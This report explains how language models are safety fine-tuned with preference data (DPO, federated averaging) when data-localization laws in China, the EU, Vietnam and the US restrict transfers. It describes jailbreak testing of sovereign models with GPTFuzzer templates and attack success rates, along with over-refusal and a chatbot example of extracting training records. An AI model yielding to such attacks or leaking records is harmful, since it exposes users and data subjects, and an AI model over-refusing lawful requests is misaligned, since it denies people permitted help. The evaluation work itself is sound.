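# Safety fine-tuning of language models when preference data must stay inside national borders

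## How safety training uses preference data, and what it means to keep that data in a country

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model so that it declines harmful requests and still answers legitimate ones. Developers use preference data, which records people's comparisons of two or more model answers to the same prompt, and red-team data, which records deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully. They usually gather all of this data in one place and train the model there. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, call this the "centralization assumption". Localization rules, the laws and orders that require data to stay in a country or set conditions on sending it abroad, can prevent this. A company that wants one model to behave safely in Brazil, India and France may be unable to combine the Brazilian, Indian and French judgments.

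### What a preference record holds

The record below is fictional, but it has the same fields as the data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which come from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models.

| Field | Content | Why it may have to stay in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks where to get abortion pills by post | The annotator wrote it, perhaps about her own life |
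| Answer A | Explains how the medicines work and names telehealth services | Model-written, so rarely personal |
| Answer B | Declines, and suggests seeing a doctor | Model-written, so rarely personal |
| Label | A scores 81 out of 100, B scores 24 | Shows her view on a contested moral question |
| Annotator | User 417: woman, 34, Catholic, living in Brazil | Narrows down who she is |
| Comment | Two sentences on what a good answer would have included | Free text, which can contain anything |

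Kirk and colleagues replaced names with ID numbers and searched the text for personal details. They still warn that someone could re-identify participants, whose conversations cover abortion, religion, immigration and disputes at work.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that the prompt and answers are often public or machine-written, and that the only sensitive part is which answer the person preferred. This fits one of their examples, in which annotators compare machine-written summaries of public Reddit posts, but not PRISM, where people typed their own questions. How much of a record has to stay in the country therefore depends partly on how it was collected, and a country that had models write the prompts would have less to protect.

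Red-team data can be restricted for reasons other than privacy. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) released 265,000 question-and-answer pairs in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, so the questions often did not come from a private person. But the categories include cybercrime and endangering national security, and an answer that gives working instructions for an attack is dangerous in any country.

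Keeping preference data in a country does not guarantee that it captures what people there think, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. A country could collect thousands of local judgments on near-identical answers and learn very little about local norms. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports an attempt to teach Llama models four sets of values (traditional, secular, survival and self-expression) from comparisons on PRISM's prompts. When the candidate answers were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance, even with 21 different models supplying answers. When a single model wrote four deliberately different answers at once, win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. An automated judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so these figures reflect what models can learn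 from the available answers, not what real annotators would choose.

The same researchers then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM and none in HH, an older and widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

### From records to a trained model

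The usual pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains the pretrained model on high-quality example answers, until it can hold a conversation. Preference data enters after that. The developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that its scores agree with the annotators' choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

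$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the two answers have equal rewards, and 0.88 if the preferred answer's reward is 2 points higher.

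In this formula, the predicted choices depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them. If Brazil and India each train a reward model and both models give an answer a score of 3, the two scores may therefore not mean the same thing. This complicates sending scores across borders in place of records.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a fixed copy of itself, called the reference model, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

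Safety training often adds a separate judgment of harm. Ji and colleagues asked annotators which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. A small model they trained on both judgments beat its untrained version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 88.6% when it was trained on a single overall preference. The training method also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

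Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalized reinforcement learning problem has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for an answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

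The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into Bradley-Terry gives the DPO loss for one record:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The gain $g(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of $y$ from its starting point. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Logarithms are natural. Training lowers the average of this loss over all records.

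In the record about abortion pills, the annotator preferred answer A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model might assign a log-probability of −42 to A and −40 to B, so it slightly favours B, the answer that declines. After some training, the model might assign −38 to A and −46 to B. A has gained 4 and B has lost 6, so the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (4 − (−6)) = 1.0. Since $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Before training, both gains were 0 and the loss was 0.693, so the model has moved towards the annotator's preference.

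The annotator's only input to the calculation is which of the two answers she preferred. If she had preferred B, the same model would have a loss of 1.313, and the next training step would push both probabilities the opposite way.

DPO is convenient when the data is scattered because it has a single training stage. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose it in *OpenFedLLM* for that reason, and because reinforcement learning is unstable and restarting a failed run across many sites takes a lot of resources. DPO is also common in centralized training. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 models.

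### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, the data holders, or clients, train locally and send model updates to a server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the standard method, federated averaging, for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The procedure is the same when the clients are countries, though there are far fewer of them and each has a data centre.

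Imagine a large country with 9,000 preference records and a small one with 1,000. The server sends both the current model. To keep things simple, follow one adjustable weight, which starts the round at 0.50. The large country trains on its own records and ends with 0.60. The small country does the same and ends with 0.20. Both send their result to the server, which averages them in proportion to the number of records:

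$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 0.60 + \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 0.20 = 0.56$$

The server sends 0.56 back to both countries, and the next round begins. Training on the small country's data lowered the weight by 0.30, but the shared weight still rose. If the small country's annotators judge answers differently from the large country's, repeated rounds can leave the small country with a model that mostly reflects the large country's judgments.

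McMahan and colleagues show that if each client takes exactly one step of gradient descent on all of its data before averaging, the result is identical to a step of training on the pooled data. Keeping the records apart then doesn't reduce accuracy, though the small country's data would be outweighed just as it would be in pooled training. But taking one step per round requires a huge number of rounds, so in practice clients take several steps before reporting. Ye and colleagues used ten. The result then no longer matches pooled training, and the mismatch is worse with heterogeneous clients, meaning clients whose data differ systematically. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that one client's training objective may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the objective for everyone.

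Traffic is manageable because clients can freeze the language model and train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues transmitted only the adapter, which had 4.2 million parameters, compared with 6.7 billion in the base model.

### What can cross a border in place of the record

Keeping preference data in a country means that the raw records never leave. Something derived from them has to, or there is no cooperation at all. The candidates differ in what they give away:

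- Model updates can reveal traces of the text. In a simple word-count model, McMahan and colleagues point out, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words a user typed. Updates to a large neural network, summed over many records, are a harder target, though attacks are still possible.
- Reward scores reveal how a population ranks a given set of answers. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) makes use of this: its test of a country's reward model is whether the scores for the options in an opinion survey line up with how people in that country actually replied.
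- Noised labels are choices that the sender has randomly altered, usually under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about one record. They hide the choice to a set degree. The prompt and answers still travel in full, so this is no help if the text is restricted.
- Synthetic examples, which a model writes in imitation of the real ones, reveal the topics and style of the originals. They may also reproduce whole passages that the model has memorized.
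- Written principles reveal the tastes of a group. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compressed the choices of two groups of PRISM annotators into short rules, and the rules showed that one group wanted concise answers while the other often wanted more detail. The samples were tiny, at 30 and 80 comparisons.
- Test results, such as the share of attacks that succeed on a local test set, reveal almost nothing about annotators. Broken down by topic, though, they show an attacker where the model is weak.

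None of these is automatically lawful to export just because it isn't the raw record.

### Measuring safety, and the two baselines

Whether any of this works "without degrading safety" depends on what one measures. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer, so lower is better. The refusal rate on harmful requests is the share of openly harmful requests that the model declines. A model can do well on this measure and still have a high attack success rate, for example if it refuses a blunt request for bomb instructions but supplies them inside a story. Over-refusal is the share of harmless, lawful requests that the model declines. It must be measured too, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other two.

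Each number also needs a breakdown by country. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time in four countries and 30% of the time in a fifth. Its 10% average is better than that of a model with a 12% rate in every country, but the second model is much safer for people in the fifth country. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar criticize existing benchmarks for reporting only aggregate quality, and they propose adding the result for the worst-off client and the gap between the best and worst groups. Under a strict reading, "without degrading safety" would then mean that no country has a higher attack success rate, a lower refusal rate on harmful requests or more over-refusal than if everyone had pooled their data.

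People also have to decide what counts as harmful in each place. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, annotators judge whether an answer enables harm or illegal acts in the target country's legal and social context, and rate severity on a five-point scale. This is slow, and the panels are small. For India, the benchmark used 12 people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English.

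Automated judges are cheaper, but they may apply the same standard in every country. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested this by giving judge models an arbitrary definition of safety concerning sports, unrelated to anything they would have learned in training, and measuring how well they applied it. The judges' built-in notions of safety proved rigid. Such a judge could mark a refusal as correct in a country where the request is legal, and over-refusal there would go uncounted.

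The results should then be compared with two baselines. One is pooled training, in which a single developer trains on every country's records, as if no localization rule existed. The other is each country training alone on its own records. If attacks succeed 30% of the time when a country trains alone, 10% after pooled training and 15% with a method that keeps records at home, that method has achieved three quarters of the reduction that pooling would have achieved.

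Many experiments compare federated training with either training alone or training on pooled data, but not both. Ye and colleagues split a single dataset among five clients and measured how often the resulting models refused harmful questions. A model trained by one client alone refused 31.35% of the time, compared with 39.04% for a model trained with federated averaging. They did not train a model on the pooled data, so their results don't show how much safety the clients lost by keeping their data separate.

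Pooled training usually gives the best average performance, and Jiang, Liu and Sarkar treat it as the upper bound, but it may not be best for every country. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, four clients held data from different fields, and the client with financial data scored 0.834 on a finance test when it trained alone, compared with 0.805 for the shared model. A country with unusual views on harmful speech could also do better by training alone.

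## What data localization laws forbid to leave a country

Localization rules come in three main forms. Some require organizations to store or process data within the country, some let data leave only on certain conditions, and some ban transfers to particular countries. Industry experts at a conference in Singapore in July 2025 complained that localization mandates and opaque transfer assessments make it harder to scale large models and deploy them in the Asia-Pacific region, as Tun-atiruj reported in *Cross-border data rules complicate AI rollout in APAC as localization pressures mount* (2025).

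Few data localization rules ban transfers outright, and a preference dataset of ordinary size can often leave the country lawfully. The PRISM preference dataset had 1,500 annotators, but many of the legal thresholds start at 10,000 or 100,000 people.

### China: storage at home and export on conditions

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) and the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) are the two statutes that matter most for training data. Stanford University's DigiChina project has translated both.

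Article 40 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires two groups to store in China the personal information they collect there: operators of critical infrastructure, and organizations that handle more personal information than a limit set by the regulator. Article 36 requires something similar of state bodies. All of them can send the data abroad if it passes a security assessment. A start-up with a few thousand annotators probably doesn't have to store its data in China, but it must meet conditions before exporting any personal information.

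The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) eased the conditions for exporting personal information from the country. These conditions depend on how many people's information an organization has exported since 1 January of the current year and whether the information is sensitive.

| People affected since 1 January | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
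|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| Over 1 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure need the security assessment however many people's data they export. Religious beliefs and medical information count as sensitive, so exporting a Chinese dataset the size of PRISM that gave each annotator's religion would require a standard contract or a certification. The exporter would also have to assess the effect on the annotators' privacy, tell them who the foreign recipient is and generally obtain their separate consent.

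The standard contract template in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Filing Guide for the Standard Contract for Exporting Personal Information* (second edition) requires the foreign recipient to return or delete the data, including backups, when the contract ends. If deletion is technically difficult, the recipient may do nothing with the data except store and protect it. It's unclear how this applies to a model already trained on the data. If a regulator decided that the model contained the records, the recipient might have to stop using it.

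Free-trade zones can set looser rules. The 2025 edition of the Beijing Municipal Government's *Data Export Management List (Negative List)* has a chapter on AI training data, covering both text and labels. If training text contains sensitive information, a security assessment is required starting at 100,000 people instead of 10,000. Between 10,000 and 100,000, a standard contract or certification is enough. Smaller training sets aren't on the list, so the PRISM-sized dataset could apparently leave without any of the three procedures, though the duties of notice and consent would remain. Only organizations registered in the Beijing zones can use the list, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 *Filing Guide*.

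Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, the authorities classify a separate category, "important data", by its economic and social importance and the harm a leak could do to national security or the public interest, rather than by privacy. Any amount of important data needs a security assessment before it leaves the country. Organizations can assume that their data isn't important unless an authority has notified them or published a list that includes it. China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* reports that the regulator has said it will not penalize a company for failing to identify important data if neither has happened. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) explains that data that is neither personal nor important can leave freely.

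Chinese regulators enforce the rules on personal information. In September 2025 they fined the Shanghai subsidiary of a multinational that had sent customer data to its French headquarters without an approved procedure or proper consent, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*. The maximum fine for a serious violation is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

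### The European Union and Vietnam: export on conditions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not generally require personal data to be stored in the EU. Personal data can move freely between member states, and Chapter V governs transfers to other countries. The simplest route is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without further safeguards. Otherwise, companies rely on Article 46, usually by signing standard contractual clauses with the recipient and assessing whether the law in the recipient's country would undermine them. Article 49 has exceptions, including explicit consent, but regulators interpret them narrowly.

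A French lab can therefore send its preference records to an American company that has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which rests on an adequacy decision. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in 2025, though Freshfields calls the confirmation temporary and expects further challenges. But by the firm's count, only 9.2% of people outside the European Economic Area live in countries with full or partial adequacy decisions.

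Regulators have become stricter about transfers to China and India. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has blocked transfers to India. The law firm Freshfields still argues that standard contractual clauses can be a valid basis for transfers if the exporter documents its assessment well, the risk of government access is minimal and technical safeguards are strong. Freshfields advises companies on these transfers, so it has an interest in their being allowed, but its advice does show that a transfer isn't banned just because there is no adequacy decision.

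Vietnam's export conditions may cover more data. Under its Law on Data, in effect since July 2025, exporters must get government approval before sending "core data" abroad and file an impact assessment before sending "important data". The government has listed 26 types of core data and 43 types of important data. Freshfields criticizes some entries as very broad, and quotes one that refers to data on organizations and citizens "that has not been made public". Read literally, that entry could include almost any unpublished Vietnamese preference data.

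### The United States: bans aimed at particular countries

The US Justice Department's bulk data rule restricts dealings with six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. It took effect on 8 April 2025, according to *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a University of Colorado Anschutz compliance page for researchers. The official eCFR still listed it in July 2026 as *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. The rule does little to stop an American company from sending preference data to France, India or Brazil, but a company that sells or licenses sensitive data there has to guard against resale to the six countries.

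The restrictions apply to certain people and companies as well as to certain countries. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, "covered persons" include companies based in a country of concern, companies at least half owned by such companies, and foreigners who mainly live there. A foreign engineer who lives in Shanghai is covered even if they work for a company in Ohio, but a Chinese citizen who lives in Ohio is covered only if the Attorney General designates them individually.

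The rule applies only to certain types of sensitive data, and usually only in bulk. Health and financial data count as bulk when they concern more than 10,000 Americans over 12 months, and certain combinations of personal identifiers count at 100,000. The thresholds for biometric identifiers, precise location and genetic data are lower. Religion and political opinions are not among the covered types. The rule would therefore not stop a company from selling a million Americans' judgments of answers about immigration to a buyer in Beijing, provided that the records contained no covered data and the seller didn't market them as coming from government employees.

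The rule bans selling data, licensing access to it and similar commercial transactions, known as data brokerage. It generally allows employment, vendor and investment agreements that give a covered person access to the data if the company meets security requirements, but it bans those that involve bulk human genetic data.

Two of the rule's examples bear on international safety research. In the first, an American researcher exchanges genetic data with a co-author in a country of concern without payment, which the rule does not treat as data brokerage. In the second, a university in a country of concern gives the researcher a grant that requires the data in return, which the rule does treat as data brokerage. An unpaid exchange between an American and a Chinese lab could therefore be lawful, while the same exchange under such a grant would not be.

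### One record under all three regimes

The table shows how the law would treat the fictional record about abortion pills if its annotator, User 417, lived in Shanghai, Lyon or Ohio instead of Brazil.

| Question | Shanghai | Lyon | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect the record? | Yes, as sensitive personal information | Yes, with extra protection for religion and health | Only if it contains listed data, such as her own health data, and belongs to a bulk set |
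| Does replacing her name with a number free it? | No | Not for whoever can match the number to her; possibly for others | No |
| Does full anonymization free it? | Yes, unless it is important data | Yes | No |
| Does viewing it from abroad count? | Yes | Yes, if an outside company or contractor views it | Yes, if the viewer is a covered person |

China's law distinguishes de-identified information from anonymized information. De-identified information can't be tied to a person without additional information, and it remains personal information. For example, a record that replaces a name with the number 417 is only de-identified, because a list matching numbers to names would identify the person. Anonymized information can't be tied to a person at all, and nobody can reverse the anonymization.

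European law is moving towards a test for personal data that depends on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *SRB v. EDPS*, a case about data very similar to preference data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that a person's opinion is information about that person, but that coded comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying who wrote them.

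Freshfields thinks the ruling could make transfers easier. A lab in Lyon that keeps the key to its annotators' names would still hold personal data, but a developer abroad who received only coded records might not. Relying on this distinction would be risky with User 417's record, because her age, religion and two sentences in her own words might be enough for someone to recognize her.

A more thorough approach is to delete the annotator's profile and comment and keep only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, which are all that DPO requires. What remains is probably anonymous in both Shanghai and Lyon if a model wrote the prompt, but a prompt the annotator wrote may still identify her. The developer also can no longer check whether the finished model serves Catholics or women worse than other people, unless the lab does those checks in its home country.

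The American rule applies to listed data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The US government is trying to stop foreign adversaries from learning about its population, and anonymous health records from 10,000 people can still help them learn about it.

### Remote access and data residency

Storing data on a local server isn't enough to comply if people abroad can open it. China's filing guide counts data as exported when foreign organizations or individuals can query, retrieve, download or export it, even if it is still stored in China. The American definition of "access" includes viewing data through a cloud platform, and companies can't avoid the rule by citing security measures that prevent such viewing.

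The Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, in a case about staff in China who could remotely view European users' data. This remote access counted as a transfer whether or not the data was stored on a Chinese server.

Restrictions on transferring data abroad affect annotation as well as training. If a French user's conversation contains personal data and a contractor's annotators in India read it on their screens, the lab has transferred the conversation to India. A developer who wants judgments from many countries on the same prompts therefore has to check the laws that apply to the prompts as well as those that apply to the judgments.

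AI companies' data residency offers don't by themselves ensure compliance with localization laws, because storage, processing and training are separate matters. When OpenAI introduced European data residency in February 2025, new ChatGPT Enterprise customers could choose to store their conversations in Europe. Developers using its API could have eligible requests processed in Europe, with nothing stored afterwards. Under a separate policy, OpenAI did not train on business customers' data unless they opted in.

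A French bank that used the service could keep its conversations in Europe, but OpenAI would not train on them, so they would not make the model safer for French users. If the bank opted in to training, it would need to ask where the training would happen and who could read the data, because a promise about storage doesn't cover either.

### Whether the law covers a trained model or an update

A model trained on a country's records may be subject to the rules when it leaves the country, even if the records stay. The main European guidance is Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The Board considers that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*), so regulators have to decide case by case whether a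 model is anonymous.

Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* describes a two-part test for whether a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. It must be unlikely that someone could identify the people whose data went into the model, and unlikely that someone could extract their personal data by querying it. If a model fails the test, sending it from France to India is a transfer of personal data, just as sending the records would be.

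The Board's opinion does not bind companies, and it leaves national regulators a lot of room to disagree. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects regulators to diverge. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had already taken a more permissive position in July 2024, arguing that a language model does not store personal data. A developer could therefore get different answers about the same adapter in Hamburg and Paris.

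The opinion is about models, but a single update can reveal more than a finished model. If a DPO update came from a single record, anyone who knew the prompt and the two answers could apply the update, see which answer had become more likely, and infer the annotator's choice. That choice is personal data only if someone can connect it to the annotator, but if the record came from a hospital with four annotators, the server's operator would have only four candidates. Averaging over thousands of people's records makes it much harder to infer any one person's choice. The legal status of an update may therefore depend on how many people contributed to it, and a small country or institution would have more trouble than a large one.

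The American rule is unusually explicit about models. In an example from its section on *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025), the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' bulk sensitive data, and users can prompt the chatbot to reproduce health records from that data. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. This is illegal, even though the subscription agreement has no terms on access to the data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could extract it.

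According to the same example, licensing a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to its training data. Licensing a model that can't reproduce the records would presumably be lawful. The same reasoning could apply to an adapter or an update, although neither appears in the example. The legal status of weights that a lab publishes for free is less clear, because data brokerage requires a commercial transaction.

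In China, a model could be harder to export than the records it was trained on. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include model weights. Beijing's list classifies valuable and sensitive material from AI development as important data if it bears on the industry's competitiveness, and gives algorithm source code, "foundation-model data" and test data as examples. An adapter trained on anonymized preferences might therefore need a security assessment even when the preferences themselves could leave freely, and the results of safety tests might need one too.

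A company could argue that model weights fall outside the chapter, because the list does not define foundation-model data and its notes limit the chapter to exports of training data, which they describe as the samples fed into a model. Even if weights are not on the list, their export could still be restricted. The Data Security Law also provides for export controls on certain data, and the list's notes refer companies to separate controls on exporting technology.

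### Is federated training "architecturally compliant"?

The legality of federated training, like that of centralized training, depends on details such as consent, de-identification and contracts, and on how each jurisdiction interprets its rules. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar make this point about centralized training. In the same passage, they argue that federated training solves the legal problem and call it "architecturally compliant", because preference data never leaves the client and only privatized updates do.

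Federated training does have legal advantages. If no record leaves China, the export thresholds for personal information don't apply to the records. There is no foreign copy to delete when a contract ends, and nobody abroad needs access to the files. Freshfields found that European regulators give weight to strong technical safeguards, so keeping the records at home would probably also help an exporter who had to justify sending the updates.

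Even when the preference records stay in the country, the model updates leave it, and they can be regulated too. How developers run the system also matters. If engineers in California can log in to a client in Shanghai to find out why training failed, and can query the preference records there, the records count as exported even if nobody copies them.

Training on data that stays in the country must also be lawful. Under Article 14 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, an organization that relies on consent must get it again if its purpose changes. Annotators who agreed to help improve a translation app haven't agreed to safety fine-tuning, and keeping their data in Shanghai doesn't change that. The GDPR likewise requires a legal basis for processing personal data, wherever the processing happens.

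Jiang, Liu and Sarkar are also imprecise about which laws create the problem. They give the EU AI Act as an example of a regulation that increasingly restricts or prohibits sending preference data to a central server. The AI Act has rules on the quality and governance of training data for high-risk systems, but the EU's restrictions on transferring personal data are in the GDPR. They later acknowledge that the AI Act creates a difficulty for one of their proposals, a version of federated training with no server, because the Act requires an identifiable deployer and a network of anonymous participants might not have one.

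"Architecturally compliant" is therefore too strong, because in Europe and the United States much depends on whether anyone can recover personal data from what crosses the border. Developers can test this by attacking their own updates before sending them, and they can reduce the risk by combining many people's records or adding noise. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists differential privacy during training as a protective measure. A developer with good test results would have a reasonable case that its updates are anonymous, though a regulator could still disagree.

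The same evidence would not be enough in China, because whether data counts as important data there depends on national interest. Noise that hides the annotators doesn't make an adapter less valuable to the AI industry. Moving the server to China wouldn't avoid the problem. Under the 2024 provisions, foreign personal information brought to China for processing can leave again without a procedure only if no Chinese personal information or important data has been added to it. If the Chinese client's updates were important data, the shared model sent back to the other countries could therefore need a security assessment too.

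## Training each country's model separately

The simplest way to comply with a localization rule is for each country to collect its own preference and red-team data, train its own model on that data, and send neither records nor updates abroad. Exporting weights then becomes an issue only if a country later releases its model to foreigners.

Many countries already have sovereign models, which domestic companies or institutions develop largely on local data as alternatives to foreign models. One reason for building them is to keep data inside the country. According to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), the founder of the Bulgarian institute INSAIT has stressed that BgGPT, which has $100 million of government backing, stores and processes data in Bulgaria. Sovereign models are the best available evidence on how safe a model turns out when a country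 trains it mostly alone. They are an imperfect test of separate training, because their developers can use any public foreign data and some of the models are built on foreign ones.

### What local training gains

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models in six languages: English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Two American models, GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, were the baseline. The other eight came from France, China, South Korea, Thailand and Sweden. The Thai model (Typhoon) and the Swedish one (Nordic-Llama3) are versions of Llama3-8B that local developers trained further on Thai and Nordic text.

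The models first answered between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per language, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Local training clearly helped in some cases. Naver's HyperClovaX answered 71.7% of the Korean questions correctly, ahead of the large French and Chinese models at 57.2% and 55.9%, though GPT-4o scored 87.6%. Alibaba's two Qwen2 models tied for first in Chinese. But Typhoon scored 45.8% in Thai, compared with 47.1% for the original Llama3-8B, and Nordic-Llama3 scored 61.4% in Norwegian, compared with 62.4% for the original. Those gaps are too small to show that the extra training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped either.

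Fifteen native speakers then rated the models from 1 to 5 on questions about local customs and on continuations of well-known novels, without knowing which model had written each response. On the customs questions, Thai raters gave Typhoon a 3.0 for fluency and the original Llama3-8B only a 1.0, so the extra training had at least improved its Thai. But they rated Llama3-8B higher for fit with Thai culture, 3.5 to 3.0. Norwegian raters gave Nordic-Llama3 a 1.8 for cultural fit and GPT-4o a 5.0, though the comparison is a little unfair because Nordic-Llama3 comes from Sweden. On the Korean novel, HyperClovaX beat GPT-4o for cultural fit, 4.7 to 4.3. With two or three raters per language, one person's taste can change a score a lot.

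### The safety test

For the safety test, Chae and colleagues used ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploiting vulnerable people, hate speech, self-harm, and defences of historical wrongs such as slavery. They put each request into 75 adversarial templates from GPTFuzzer, an automated attack tool, which gave 750 outputs per model. The published results leave out GPT-4o and HyperClovaX and add a larger Llama3.

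| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to the 10 plain requests | Attack success rate with templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Meta, US | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral-123B | Mistral, France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2, large version | Alibaba, China | 0 | 61.5% |
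| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 | 73.6% |

The most informative comparison is between Llama3-8B and the two models that local developers made from it. By Chae and colleagues' counts, the Thai model is 2.2 times as vulnerable as the original and the Nordic model 4.5 times, although they describe both as roughly two to three times as vulnerable. The Nordic model also answered half of the requests when they were undisguised.

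The wider comparison, between American and sovereign models, is much weaker. With GPT-4o missing, Meta is the only company on the American side, so the results don't show whether sovereign models are unusually weak or Llama 3 is unusually good at resisting this one attack. Chae and colleagues attribute the high rates to smaller companies with limited global reach, but that description doesn't seem to fit Alibaba. They acknowledge that other attacks, such as ones spread over several turns of conversation, might change the ranking. The 750 outputs also come from only ten requests, so they are less informative than outputs from 750 different requests would be.

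### Later tests of sovereign models

The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 local models, many of them more recent, from nine countries. Each was tested with 450 attacks in its own language, many of them about local harms. The South Korean set includes fraud against tenants who pay large lump-sum deposits (*jeonse*). Ten leading global models were tested with the attacks for all nine countries and the United States.

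Only seven of the 27 local models had an attack success rate below 35%. In four of those seven, most failed attacks produced an irrelevant or incoherent reply rather than a refusal. The French model CroissantLLM had a rate of 8.0%, lower than most of the global models, but it scored near chance on a general knowledge test. Choi and colleagues call this "comprehension-masked safety". It is unreliable because making such a model more capable could also make it more dangerous.

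The global models varied even more. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 47.1% against GPT-5.4 and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3. They succeeded 92.0% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick, which comes from the company that did best in Chae and colleagues' test. A country that replaced its own model with a foreign one would therefore not necessarily be safer. All of these rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, because the benchmark kept only attacks that had already worked on another model.

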